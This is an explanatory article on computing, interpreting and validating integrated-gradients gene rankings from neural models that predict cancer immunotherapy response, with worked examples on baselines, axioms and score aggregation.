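# Integrated-gradients gene rankings from treatment-response models: how to compute, read and validate them

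## Predicting treatment response from gene activity, and four things a gene score may mean

A treatment-response model uses measurements made before treatment to estimate the probability that the treatment will work for a patient. In cancer research, the measurements are often the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tumour sample, and the model is often a neural network, which does too many calculations for a person to follow. Researchers therefore use an attribution method, such as integrated gradients (IG), to give each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. IG moves in steps from a reference expression profile (the baseline) to the patient's own profile and adds up how steeply the model's output changes with each gene along the way. Researchers then average each gene's scores over many patients and sort the averages to produce a ranked list of genes.

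The scores in such a list describe a model. They sometimes also reflect the biology of response, but a model fitted to a few hundred patients could easily have turned out differently.

### Gene activity in a piece of tumour

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression. RNA sequencing reads fragments of the RNA and assigns each one to a gene. Long genes yield more fragments than short ones at the same expression level, and some samples yield more fragments overall, so analysts usually convert the counts to transcripts per million (TPM). They divide each gene's count by its length in kilobases, divide the result by the sum of these per-kilobase values over all genes, and multiply by a million. For example, a gene two kilobases long with 400 fragments has 200 per kilobase, and if the values for all genes sum to 4 million, its TPM is 50. The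 TPM values in a sample always add up to a million, so when one gene's share rises, the combined share of the others falls.

In bulk sequencing the laboratory extracts RNA from the whole piece of tissue at once. A biopsy contains cancer cells, blood vessels, connective tissue and several kinds of immune cell, so the reading for a gene is roughly a weighted average:

bulk level of a gene ≈ sum over cell types of (that type's share of the RNA × the gene's level in that type)

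*CXCL13* is a gene for a signalling protein that attracts immune cells. *CXCL13 Expression Promotes CAR T Cell Antitumor Activity* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that T cells are its main source in tumours, and that the T cells expressing it are mostly "exhausted" cells, which long stimulation has worn down, and their precursors. If these cells supply 2% of the RNA in one biopsy and 10% in another, the bulk reading for *CXCL13* will be about five times higher in the second, even if each T cell behaves identically in both. Much of what looks like a difference in gene activity in bulk data is a difference in how many cells of each type the samples contain.

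Each patient also has a label recording whether they responded to treatment. The examples here concern immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block proteins such as PD-1, PD-L1 and CTLA-4, which otherwise hold back an immune attack on the tumour. Only 10 to 40 percent of patients do well on them, depending on the cancer, according to ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs*. Most studies label patients by applying a standard set of rules, called RECIST, to their scans. Patients whose tumours disappear (complete response) or shrink enough (partial response) count as responders, and those with stable or growing disease count as non-responders.

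That line is a debatable convention. Litchfield, Reading and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of tumor- and T cell-intrinsic mechanisms of sensitization to checkpoint inhibition*, used it and called it conservative, since a patient whose disease stays stable for years has arguably benefited. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches*, suggest that survival or clinical benefit may suit immunotherapy better, because these drugs can help patients for a long time without shrinking their tumors much. The model learns to predict whichever definition a study adopts, so every gene score depends on that definition.

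### Why so many models fit equally well

A typical expression profile covers around 15,000 genes, but a large cohort of treated patients has a few hundred people. IMvigor210, a bladder cancer trial used in many of these studies, supplies 298.

Two linear models can make the same predictions while relying on different genes, and neural networks have even more freedom to do so. A linear model multiplies each gene's expression value by a weight and adds up the results. Its predictions are *Xw*, where *X* has one row per patient and one column per gene, and *w* holds the weights. With 298 patients and 15,672 genes, there are at least 15,374 independent directions *v* for which *Xv* = 0. Adding any of them to the weights changes how much the model relies on each gene but leaves the predictions for all 298 patients the same, since *X*(*w* + *v*) = *Xw*.

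Co-expression, the tendency of genes to rise and fall together across patients, makes the problem worse because it persists in new data. If two genes had identical values in every patient, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) would all produce the same predictions. The second gene would be irrelevant in the first model, the only gene used in the second, and would appear to count against response in the third. No two real genes match exactly, but T-cell genes do rise and fall together. *Transcriptional upregulation of CXCL13 is correlated with a favorable response*, a study of lung adenocarcinoma, reports that *CXCL13* rises with *CD8A*, *GZMB*, *PRF1* and several other genes of activated killer T cells.

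When genes are co-expressed, a lasso penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, while a ridge penalty spreads the weight among them. Both can improve prediction, but the weights then reflect the penalty as much as the tumours. More patients would help. Wang and colleagues say deep learning usually needs thousands to millions of samples. Litchfield and colleagues pooled 12 cohorts and reached 1,008 patients, which is at the bottom of that range.

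One comparison suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Liang, Chhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability*, compared five bulk-RNA response models and found little reproducible overlap in the pathways behind them. The models differ in design, gene panels and training patients, so the lack of overlap can't be attributed to scarce data alone.

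### COMPASS, a model with named concepts

One of the five was COMPASS, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026. It makes a good running example because its designers took interpretability seriously and drew biological conclusions from it. *Generalizable AI predicts immunotherapy outcomes across cancers and treatments*, the May 2025 preprint by Shen, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the construction in detail.

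To make up for the shortage of patients, they trained the model in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, used 10,184 tumours of 33 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. It used no information about treatment or response, although ecancer's account suggests otherwise. For each tumour, the program made a slightly damaged copy by either setting about a tenth of the gene values to zero or adding small random noise. It then adjusted the model to place the tumour and its copy close together and a different patient's tumour further away. The second stage, fine-tuning, used outcomes from 1,133 patients in 16 cohorts with seven cancer types. Of these patients, 346 (30.5%) were responders.

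The definition of a responder varies slightly across those cohorts. Most use the scan rules above. In one melanoma cohort, responders also include patients with stable disease who lived longer than a year, and in a glioblastoma cohort, the definition is based partly on what pathologists saw in tissue after treatment.

The model feeds expression values for 15,672 genes into a transformer, a type of network in which the representation of each gene can take in information from all the others. The next layers combine the genes into 132 published signatures, such as a list of genes typical of B cells, and then combine the signatures into 43 broader concepts, such as cytotoxic T cells, the interferon-gamma pathway and endothelial cells. Both steps use weighted sums, with weights learned in training. Cancer type is the 44th concept. A small classifier then turns the 44 numbers into a probability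 of response. This design is called a "concept bottleneck" because the classifier receives no other information about the tumour.

This design reduces the freedom described above. Fine-tuning only the classifier adjusts 182 parameters, and fine-tuning the concept layers as well adjusts 2,144, compared with 1,018,784 for the whole model. The whole-model version did worse when the large cohorts were held out, which Shen and colleagues attribute to overfitting, a close fit to the training patients that fails on new ones. Some freedom remains, because the path from genes to concepts still runs through about a million weights that were set in pretraining, without using treatment response.

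The concept names can also mislead. The transformer mixes genes before the signatures collect them, so the B-cell score can depend on genes that appear in no B-cell list. Pretraining doesn't fix the score's direction either, because it compares tumours by the cosine of the angle between their 44 scores, and that cosine stays the same if one concept changes sign in every tumour. In IMvigor210 the B-cell score tends to be high when the B-cell genes *CD19* and *MS4A1* are low. Shen and colleagues found this by checking the genes, and sensibly interpret a high score as B-cell deficiency, the opposite of what the label suggests.

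Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a model without data from the IMvigor210 trial, then applied it to that trial. They took 33 patients whose tumours were full of T cells but who did not respond to treatment, and clustered them by their concept scores. One cluster had high endothelial scores, which they interpret as blood-vessel remodelling that keeps T cells out. Another had high scores for TGF-β, a signalling pathway linked to scarring and immune suppression. The remaining three clusters combined signs of CD4 T-cell dysfunction with B-cell deficiency. They call these patterns resistance programmes, and suggest that patients with high TGF-β or endothelial scores might benefit from a second drug that targets the corresponding pathway.

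Earlier work on the same trial had already linked TGF-β to poor outcomes, so the reading has some support, but two choices in the analysis limit it. Shen and colleagues picked the 16 concepts to display by their correlation with the model's *predicted* response, and they clustered only patients whose outcome the model predicted correctly. The clusters therefore describe how the model correctly predicts non-response. They are also small, with 33 people in five groups.

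None of these results came from IG. The preprint ranks the concepts with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging over many combinations of present and absent inputs. Shen and colleagues applied SHAP to the final classifier, whose inputs are the 44 concepts, so it gives no scores for genes. For genes, they drew "personalized response maps", diagrams with lines from genes through signatures and concepts to the prediction. The figure caption describes the lines as attention weights, which are the learned weights in the model's sums, but the methods section describes them as correlations, across the cohort, between the two quantities that each line joins. Neither measures how much the predicted probability would change if one gene's value changed. IG could measure this, because every step in COMPASS from gene to probability is differentiable.

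### Four claims about one gene

The publicity for COMPASS describes such explanations in two different ways. Harvard Medical School's *Tool could eventually identify which patients will benefit most* describes the model as providing "a rationale for its output". Zitnik Lab's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Nature Medicine* (2026), a notice from the group that built COMPASS, describes it as highlighting "the biology driving that response". A rationale for the model's output is a fact about the program, and it takes a good deal more evidence to establish what drives response in patients.

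Suppose an IG ranking from a response model puts *CXCL13* near the top. Calling the gene important could mean any of four things: that the model relies on it, that it carries information about response, that it marks who benefits from this treatment, or that changing it would change response. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a gene could drive response even if a particular model relies on a co-expressed gene instead.

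**The model relies on the gene.** The trained model's output depends on the value entered for *CXCL13*. IG addresses this claim directly, and checking it requires only the model and some profiles to run through it, not new patients. COMPASS provides only a hint of such reliance, because its exhausted-T-cell concept repeatedly ranked among the most informative and *CXCL13* is expressed mostly in exhausted T cells, but that ranking scores concepts rather than individual genes. Reliance is also specific to one trained model. An equally accurate model might rely on *CD8A* and give *CXCL13* almost no weight, and neither model's ranking would be wrong.

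**The gene carries information about response.** In the population of patients who receive the drug, the odds of response differ with the level of *CXCL13*. Evidence for this has to come from patients, preferably ones whose data were not used to build the model, and does not require a neural network. Litchfield and colleagues assembled data on 1,008 people treated with checkpoint inhibitors, in 12 cohorts, and estimated each marker's effect within each cohort before pooling. The odds ratio per standard deviation of expression was 1.38 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.73) for *CXCL13* and 1.45 for *CD8A*. If 30% of patients respond at one level of *CXCL13*, about 37% would respond one standard deviation higher. The *CXCL13* estimate may rest on fewer than 1,008 patients, because it belongs to a supplementary group of markers that were specific to one tumour type or not measurable in enough samples.

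The review *Potential Role of CXCL13/CXCR5 Signaling in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Treatment in Cancer* summarises work by Goswami and colleagues, who also found that high *CXCL13* was associated with better responses in two bladder cancer trials. One of them was IMvigor210, so the finding is not independent support for a model trained on that trial. The association looks solid but modest, and it would look much the same if *CXCL13* had no effect on response and only reflected the number of T cells.

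**The gene marks who benefits from this treatment.** Patients with high *CXCL13* might do better on a checkpoint inhibitor because the drug helps them more, or because they would have done better on any treatment. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison group on another treatment. If the drug helps high-*CXCL13* patients more, the difference in outcome between the inhibitor and the alternative must vary with *CXCL13* level. Everyone in the Litchfield data received an inhibitor, so a larger sample of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues found that high *CXCL13* was also associated with longer survival in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection not built around these drugs, which is some reason to suspect that part of the association is general prognosis. Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, a summary of the published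 paper, reports that the COMPASS team acknowledged they could not tell the two explanations apart without patients on other treatments.

**Changing the gene would change response.** This causal claim matters most to people looking for drug targets, and testing it requires intervening on the gene itself. Zhou and colleagues engineered mouse CAR T cells (T cells fitted with a receptor for a chosen tumour target) to produce extra *CXCL13*, then gave them to mice with melanoma tumours, with or without an antibody that blocks PD-1. Ordinary CAR T cells gained little from the antibody, but the *CXCL13*-producing cells controlled tumours markedly better with it than without it, in groups of six to eight mice. This is causal evidence for this gene in these cells, which no ranking can provide. However, no patient received the cells, and the experiment forced the gene on in engineered cells, not in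 the T cells a patient's tumour already contains.

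## Computing integrated gradients for one patient

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) and tested it on networks for images, text and molecules. The same formula works for gene expression.

Call the model's output *F*, the patient's profile *x* and the baseline *x*′. The score of gene *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

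The first factor is the gene's value in the patient minus its value in the baseline. The second is the average of the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ as α runs from 0 to 1 and all the genes move together in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. At each point, this gradient is the rate at which the output would change if gene *i* alone changed slightly. A positive score means the gene's change from baseline raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the score is the weight times the difference, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

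Integrated gradients can be worked out by hand for a two-gene model with a threshold, F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is 0 until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, then rises one for one with the sum. The patient's values are (2, 1), so the output is 2. On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0), the profile at α is (2α, α), which reaches the threshold at α = 1/3. Each gene's gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying this average by each gene's change from the baseline gives scores of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for gene 1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for gene 2. The scores sum to 2, the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's.

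An older shortcut, gradient times input, multiplies each gene's value by the model's slope at the patient's profile. It gives attributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 even though the model's output is 2, because it doesn't account for the flat stretch below the threshold.

Other baselines give other IG scores:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Gene 1 score | Gene 2 score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
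| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model and patient. With a baseline of (1, 1), gene 2 scores zero because the patient's value for that gene equals the baseline value, even though lowering gene 2 would lower the output. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the gene, and a list of scores means little without a stated baseline.

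### The axioms behind the formula

Sundararajan and colleagues designed their method from properties that any reasonable set of attribution scores should have. They didn't rely on experiments to justify it, because every test they could think of could not separate mistakes by the attribution method from odd behaviour by the model or the effects of feeding it unnatural inputs.

One is **sensitivity**, which requires that if the patient and the baseline differ in a single gene and the outputs differ, that gene gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy this axiom. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the only input gets a gradient score of zero. IG from a baseline of 0 gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output. Response models also have flat stretches, because a probability levels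 off near 0 and 1. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any gene that never affects the output.

**Implementation invariance** requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. IG satisfies it because it uses only the gradients of the function the network computes. The axiom doesn't cover models that agree only on the training patients, because they are different functions and IG can score them differently.

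**Completeness** means that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. **Linearity** means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For an ensemble that averages the outputs of five networks, one can therefore average the five sets of scores. **Symmetry** means that two inputs get equal scores if they are interchangeable in the model and their values equal each other in the patient and in the baseline. Co-expressed genes do not usually meet these conditions, because a model may weight them very differently.

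The 2017 paper argued that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry, but others later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave firmer support for IG's uniqueness with four sets of axioms, each of which only IG satisfies within a class of methods. These axioms determine the formula but not the baseline, since all three rows of the table satisfy them.

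### Choosing which output to explain

Most response models compute a logit *z*, which can be any number, and then convert it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Some networks compute two logits, one for response and one for non-response, and the probability depends only on the difference between them.

In a two-logit network, scores for the response logit alone can be misleading. A gene that raises both logits by 3 gets a score of 3 for the response logit but doesn't change the predicted probability of response. Its score for the difference between the logits is 0. *Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) used this difference for a model that distinguishes inflammatory bowel disease from health by the bacteria in stool samples, so a positive score always pointed towards disease. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026)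 explained only the predicted class's logit in models that detect and classify cancer from RNA in blood.

The choice between logit and probability mostly affects how much each patient counts when researchers average the scores. In a logistic regression, switching from logit to probability multiplies all of a patient's scores by the same factor, (p(x) − p(x′))/(z(x) − z(x′)), so the order of the genes stays the same. With a baseline at z = 0, the factor is 0.19 for a patient at z = 2 but only 0.08 for a patient at z = 6, so patients with confident predictions count for less. In a deep network, the order of the genes can also change. The logit, or the difference of logits, is the better default for ranking genes, but the probability is easier to explain to a doctor who wants to know how a predicted chance of 60% came about.

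The chosen output has to stay the same along the whole path. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, holds the class predicted for the sample fixed at every step, because otherwise completeness fails. For a response model, explaining "response" for every patient is safer. If the target is the predicted class, a positive score points towards response in patients predicted to respond and away from it in patients predicted not to, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

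### Steps and the completeness check

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

For one patient, the procedure is as follows.

1. Switch off dropout and any other randomness in the model, and fix the output to explain.
2. Choose a baseline and preprocess it exactly like the patient's profile.
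3. Compute the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points, average it for each gene, and multiply by that gene's distance from the baseline.
4. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′).
5. If the two differ by more than about 5%, double *m* and repeat.

In the two-gene model with baseline (0, 0), the total should be 2. Five steps give 2.4, ten give 2.1, fifty give 2.04 and a hundred give 2.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. *AGOP-IxG* uses 50 steps. Each gradient calculation returns the slopes for all the genes at once, so running 300 steps for each of the 298 patients in IMvigor210 takes 89,400 calculations, whether the profile has 20 genes or 15,672.

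When the patient's output is close to the baseline's, a percentage gap is meaningless, so an absolute limit works better. A gap that doesn't shrink as *m* grows is usually caused by a bug, such as dropout left on or a target class that changes along the path.

A small gap shows only that the attributions have the right total. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so it also helps to check that the top genes keep their ranks when *m* doubles. A bad baseline or a model trained on shuffled outcomes can produce an equally small gap.

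### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. Gene expression has no obvious equivalent. The choice matters because different baselines can lead to different attributions, as they did in studies from brain imaging, geoscience and other fields reviewed in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025).

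With a **zero-count baseline**, the researcher compares the patient with a sample in which no gene is expressed. This baseline is the same in every study and needs no reference patients, so results are easy to reproduce. Comparing silent with expressed is also intuitive for a single gene, but no living tissue has every gene silent.

A zero baseline also hides the effect of absent genes. If a patient's tumour has almost no *CD19*, a B-cell gene, its value is close to the baseline and its score is tiny, even if the lack of B cells lowered the prediction. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same problem in pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values are the sign of disease.

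Analysts often standardise each gene by subtracting its mean over the training patients and dividing by its standard deviation. An input of all zeros is then the cohort mean, so a paper that reports a "zero baseline" may mean either no expression or average expression. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, used zeros on standardised data to explain models that recognise cancer types. Mostafa and colleagues did the same for their models. Standardising changes the scores only because zero now stands for a different profile. The rescaling itself has no effect, because the changes in the gene's distance from the baseline and in the model's slope cancel.

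With the cohort mean as the baseline, unusually low expression counts as much as unusually high expression, so the missing *CD19* can get a large score. But the mean depends on which patients are in the cohort. If the cohort mixes bladder cancer with melanoma, the average profile matches neither, and some of the scores may reflect the tissue the tumour came from. The model's output at the mean also isn't necessarily neutral.

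**An average non-responder** is the baseline that best matches the question most researchers have, which is how a patient with a high predicted chance of responding differs from people the drug did not help. Tripathy, Frohock and colleagues (2025) made the equivalent choice for Alzheimer's disease in *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers*, using the average of the healthy controls in the training data. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* describes a similar comparison of tumours with a median normal sample.

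The best evidence that a contrasting group can help comes from a related problem in genomics. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) studied a network that predicts which segments of RNA a cell keeps in different tissues (*Enhanced Integrated Gradients*). They grouped its 1,357 inputs into 781 sets and tested which sets scored higher in brain-specific segments than in a random sample. No sets did with a baseline of zeros, but 621 did when the baseline was the median of segments that every tissue keeps. They caution that finding more sets is not necessarily better. With the contrasting baseline, the scores also reflect whatever separates optional segments from permanent ones, not only what is specific to the brain.

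In response models, the average non-responder can be a poor baseline because non-responders differ from one another, as the COMPASS clusters suggest. An average of tumours with and without blood-vessel remodelling may resemble neither. If most non-responders come from one hospital or cancer type, the comparison also includes differences between hospitals or cancer types. For a patient predicted not to respond, the scores explain only how that patient differs from other non-responders, so an average responder would be a more useful baseline. Either average should be computed from training patients only, so that test patients' outcomes don't leak into their own explanations.

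Some researchers want a separate baseline for each patient. Morasso and colleagues look for one on the model's decision boundary, where neither class is favoured, and have tested the idea on synthetic data. In a response model, that boundary is a 50% chance of response, which is hardly neutral when about 30% of patients respond. Geiger and colleagues say the baseline should also be medically plausible and close to the patient, and they use generative models to produce a healthy version of each patient's image. They prove that if this version differs from the original only in the diseased parts, only those parts get scores. The proof is sound, because IG gives zero to any input that is the same in the patient and the baseline. The hard part is producing such a baseline. For gene data, that would require knowing what a responder's tumour would look like if it were resistant.

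**Many reference patients.** Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid picking a single baseline by averaging IG over many. Their method, expected gradients, is

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The program draws a reference patient *x*′ from the training data and a random α between 0 and 1, computes the expression, and repeats. Apart from sampling error, the scores sum to the patient's output minus the average output over the reference patients. If the model is well calibrated and its output is a probability, this average is close to the response rate in the reference group, so the scores explain why the patient's predicted chance of response is above or below that rate.

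Expected gradients differs from IG with the cohort mean as the baseline. Suppose the three baselines in the table are three reference patients. Expected gradients gives gene 1 a score of 7/9 and gene 2 a score of 5/9. These sum to 4/3, which is the patient's output of 2 minus the reference patients' average output of 2/3. The mean of the three reference profiles is (1, 1/3), and IG with this mean profile as the baseline gives scores of 1 and 2/3, which sum to 5/3. The totals differ because the model's output for the mean profile is 1/3, not 2/3.

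In a benchmark on synthetic data with correlated inputs, expected gradients beat ordinary IG on 17 of 18 measures. The margins were mostly small, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where the plain gradient scored 0.10. Erion and colleagues also applied expected gradients to a network that uses gene expression to predict how well drugs kill a leukaemia patient's cells, which is close to the task here. According to *FRInGe* (2026), expected gradients gives more stable results in practice because they depend less on any one baseline.

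However, the analyst still has to choose a reference group in place of a single baseline. If a bladder cancer patient is compared with melanoma patients, genes that distinguish bladder from skin may get high scores. Averaging can also hide disagreement between references. In the table, gene 1's score ranges from 0 to 4/3 depending on the reference. For most response models, a reasonable default is to use expected gradients with training patients of the same cancer type as references, and to report how much each gene's score varies between them. A second run with only non-responders as references would show which genes' scores depend on the choice of reference group.

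### Profiles that no patient has

The points between the baseline and the patient's profile can be unrealistic even when the baseline is realistic. IG gives the gradients at all these points equal weight, but training shapes the model's behaviour only around profiles like those of the training patients. Elsewhere, the gradients may reflect little more than the network's design.

The path from zero is the most clearly unrealistic. Halfway along it, the TPM values add up to half a million, but any real sample's values add up to a million. A path between two real patients is more realistic because its TPM values always sum to a million, and the halfway profile is what a laboratory would measure if it mixed equal amounts of RNA from the two tumours. A biopsy is already a mixture of cells, so a mixed profile isn't absurd, but no patient has a tumour that is half bladder cancer and half melanoma.

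Most models take logarithms of the expression values first, so a straight path between the log values is curved on the original scale. If a gene's expression is 1,000 TPM in the patient and 0 in the baseline, the halfway point is 500 TPM on the original scale but about 31 TPM when the path is straight on the usual log₂(TPM + 1) scale. Two researchers with equivalent models and the same baseline can therefore get different scores if one computes integrated gradients on the TPM values and the other on their logarithms.

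Jha and colleagues tried to keep the path near real data. One of their paths moves between neighbouring samples. Another is a straight line in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to shrink each sample to a few numbers and rebuild it. Starting from zeros, the neighbour path gave 488 significant sets of inputs, the autoencoder path gave 85, and the ordinary straight line gave none. From the median baseline, all the paths gave similar numbers, so in that model at least, the shape of the path mattered much less with a sensible baseline. A simpler precaution is to plot the model's output against α. If most of the change happens where the profiles don't resemble any patient's, the scores are less trustworthy.

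### How other attribution methods differ

**SHAP** switches genes from the reference value to the patient's value one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each gene's changes over all possible orders. In the two-gene model with reference (0, 0), switching gene 1 first adds 1, and switching gene 2 then adds another 1. If gene 2 is switched first, it adds nothing, and gene 1 then adds 2. The averages are 3/2 for gene 1 and 1/2 for gene 2, whereas IG gave 4/3 and 2/3. Both results are correct, and each pair sums to 2.

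SHAP doesn't need gradients, so it also works for models built from decision trees. With 15,672 genes, there are far too many orders to try them all, and even one order takes one run of the model per gene, so software relies on sampling or approximation. Bontonou and colleagues chose IG over SHAP for this reason. SHAP's intermediate profiles are also less realistic than IG's, since they may combine the patient's *CD8A* with another person's *GZMB* although the two genes normally rise and fall together.

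**DeepLIFT** and **layer-wise relevance propagation** pass the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. DeepLIFT divides it according to how much each unit's activity differs from its activity at a reference input. Both methods need only about one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that they break implementation invariance, meaning they can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. They demonstrate this with two networks for a function that equals max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) when both inputs are positive. At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's standard rule gives scores of 3/2 and −1/2 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. IG gives 3/2 and −1/2 for both. On a real network, these methods may give scores close to IG's, but Morasso and colleagues note that attribution methods usually give inconsistent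 results on the same task.

**Attention weights** are the proportions in which a transformer mixes information from its inputs. They are appealing because the model already computes them for every prediction. But they are never negative, so, as Nelson points out, they can't distinguish a bacterium that counts towards disease from one that counts against it. The same would be true of genes that count towards or against response. Inputs can also affect the output by routes other than attention, so a gene with a small attention weight may still change the prediction substantially.

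## Turning patient scores into a ranking of genes and pathways

Integrated gradients scores every gene for every patient, so a model of 15,672 genes produces about 4.7 million scores for the 298 patients in IMvigor210. To reduce these to a published ranking with one number per gene, researchers decide how to average the scores, which patients to include, whether to rescale, and where to cut the list. Any of these decisions can change the top genes, even when the model and its scores stay the same.

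### Signed and absolute averages

If a gene scores +2 in half the patients and −2 in the rest, its signed mean is 0, the same as for a gene the model ignores. Its absolute mean, which drops the minus signs before averaging, is 2, which could put it near the top of the list. The signed mean measures the gene's net effect on predictions across the cohort, while the absolute mean measures how much the gene typically moves a prediction in either direction.

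Signed means preserve completeness, so their sum over all genes equals the average output minus the baseline output. Absolute means lose this property. They also lose the direction of each effect, so a reader can't tell whether a gene counted for or against response. Noise also inflates them. If a gene's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the signed mean approaches zero as patients are added, but the absolute mean approaches about 0.8σ. A gene with erratic scores can therefore outrank one with a small, consistent effect.

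With some baselines, the signed mean cannot be used to rank genes. Expected gradients averages IG over many reference patients, and if those are the same patients whose scores are being averaged, every gene's signed mean is exactly zero. In any model, the scores cancel in pairs because patient A's score with B as the reference is the negative of B's score with A as the reference. Both calculations use the same gradients along the same line. In a linear model, the signed mean is also zero when the baseline is the mean of the scored patients. A signed ranking from either analysis would reflect only sampling and rounding error.

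### Which patients to average

Splitting the patients by outcome avoids that cancellation and often matches the research question better. The table shows four invented genes in a cohort where 30% of patients responded.

| Gene | Score in responders | Score in non-responders | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
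| C | +2 | −2 | −0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| D | half +2, half −2 | half +2, half −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Gene B has the highest signed mean, although its score is the same in every patient. Genes C and D tie on the absolute mean, but only C's scores differ between responders and non-responders. The model might use gene D in opposite ways in two cancer types, which would be worth knowing but wouldn't make it a general marker of response. Gene A matters only in responders, who are the minority, so it ranks last on the absolute mean. Weighting the two classes equally would raise its absolute mean to 1.5, above gene B's. Studies of models that recognise cancer types also rank genes separately for each class.

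The classes should be the patients' actual outcomes. Completeness means that patients with higher predictions have higher total scores, so some genes must score higher in predicted responders than in predicted non-responders, even if the predictions are worthless. Such a difference isn't guaranteed between actual responders and non-responders, provided these patients weren't used to build the model.

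Scores from training patients partly reflect how the model memorised those patients. In a small cohort, researchers usually use cross-validation to get scores for unseen patients. They train five models, each on four fifths of the patients, and use each model to score the remaining fifth. A gene's average score then combines results from five models, so a gene that scores 5 in one fold and 0 in the other four gets the same mean as a gene that scores 1 in all five. Researchers should therefore report the score from each fold with the ranking.

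### Scores that follow expression levels

A few patients with extreme predictions can dominate an average. Suppose one patient has scores of 10 for gene 1 and 8 for gene 2, and three others each have 0.5 for gene 1 and 1 for gene 2. Gene 1 has the higher mean, 2.88 against 2.75, although gene 2 scored higher in three of the four patients. Dividing each patient's scores by the sum of their absolute values before averaging gives gene 2 the higher mean, 0.61 against 0.39.

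A second problem comes from the IG formula itself, and rescaling patients doesn't fix it. An IG score is the gene's distance from the baseline times an average gradient, so genes far from the baseline tend to get large scores whatever the model has learned. In *Learning chemical sensitivity reveals mechanisms of cellular response*, Connell, Garcia and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with ChemProbe, a network that predicts how many cancer cells survive a given dose of a compound. Its inputs are the expression of 19,144 genes and the compound's structure and concentration. They computed IG for seven newly sequenced cell lines, using a baseline of zeros on standardised data, and found that the scores correlated with the cell lines' expression levels. The scores also correlated strongly with those from an untrained copy of the network and from a copy trained on scrambled outcomes.

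They corrected the scores by standardising them within each cell line, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Afterwards the scores no longer correlated with those from the two control networks. They must have standardised each gene separately, across the many compounds paired with a cell line, because rescaling one list of scores as a whole can't change its correlation with anything. The corrected score therefore shows whether a gene matters more for a given compound than for others in the same cells.

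The correction seems to have worked. Compounds with the same known protein target had similar corrected scores, and these scores matched compounds by target better than either control network or a comparison of chemical structures did. For compounds that trigger ferroptosis, a type of cell death, the highest-scoring genes included five known to be involved. Only one of them, *GPX4*, differed significantly in expression between the two cell lines compared, so expression differences alone don't explain the result. Connell and colleagues still warn that top genes may reflect useful patterns in the data rather than causes.

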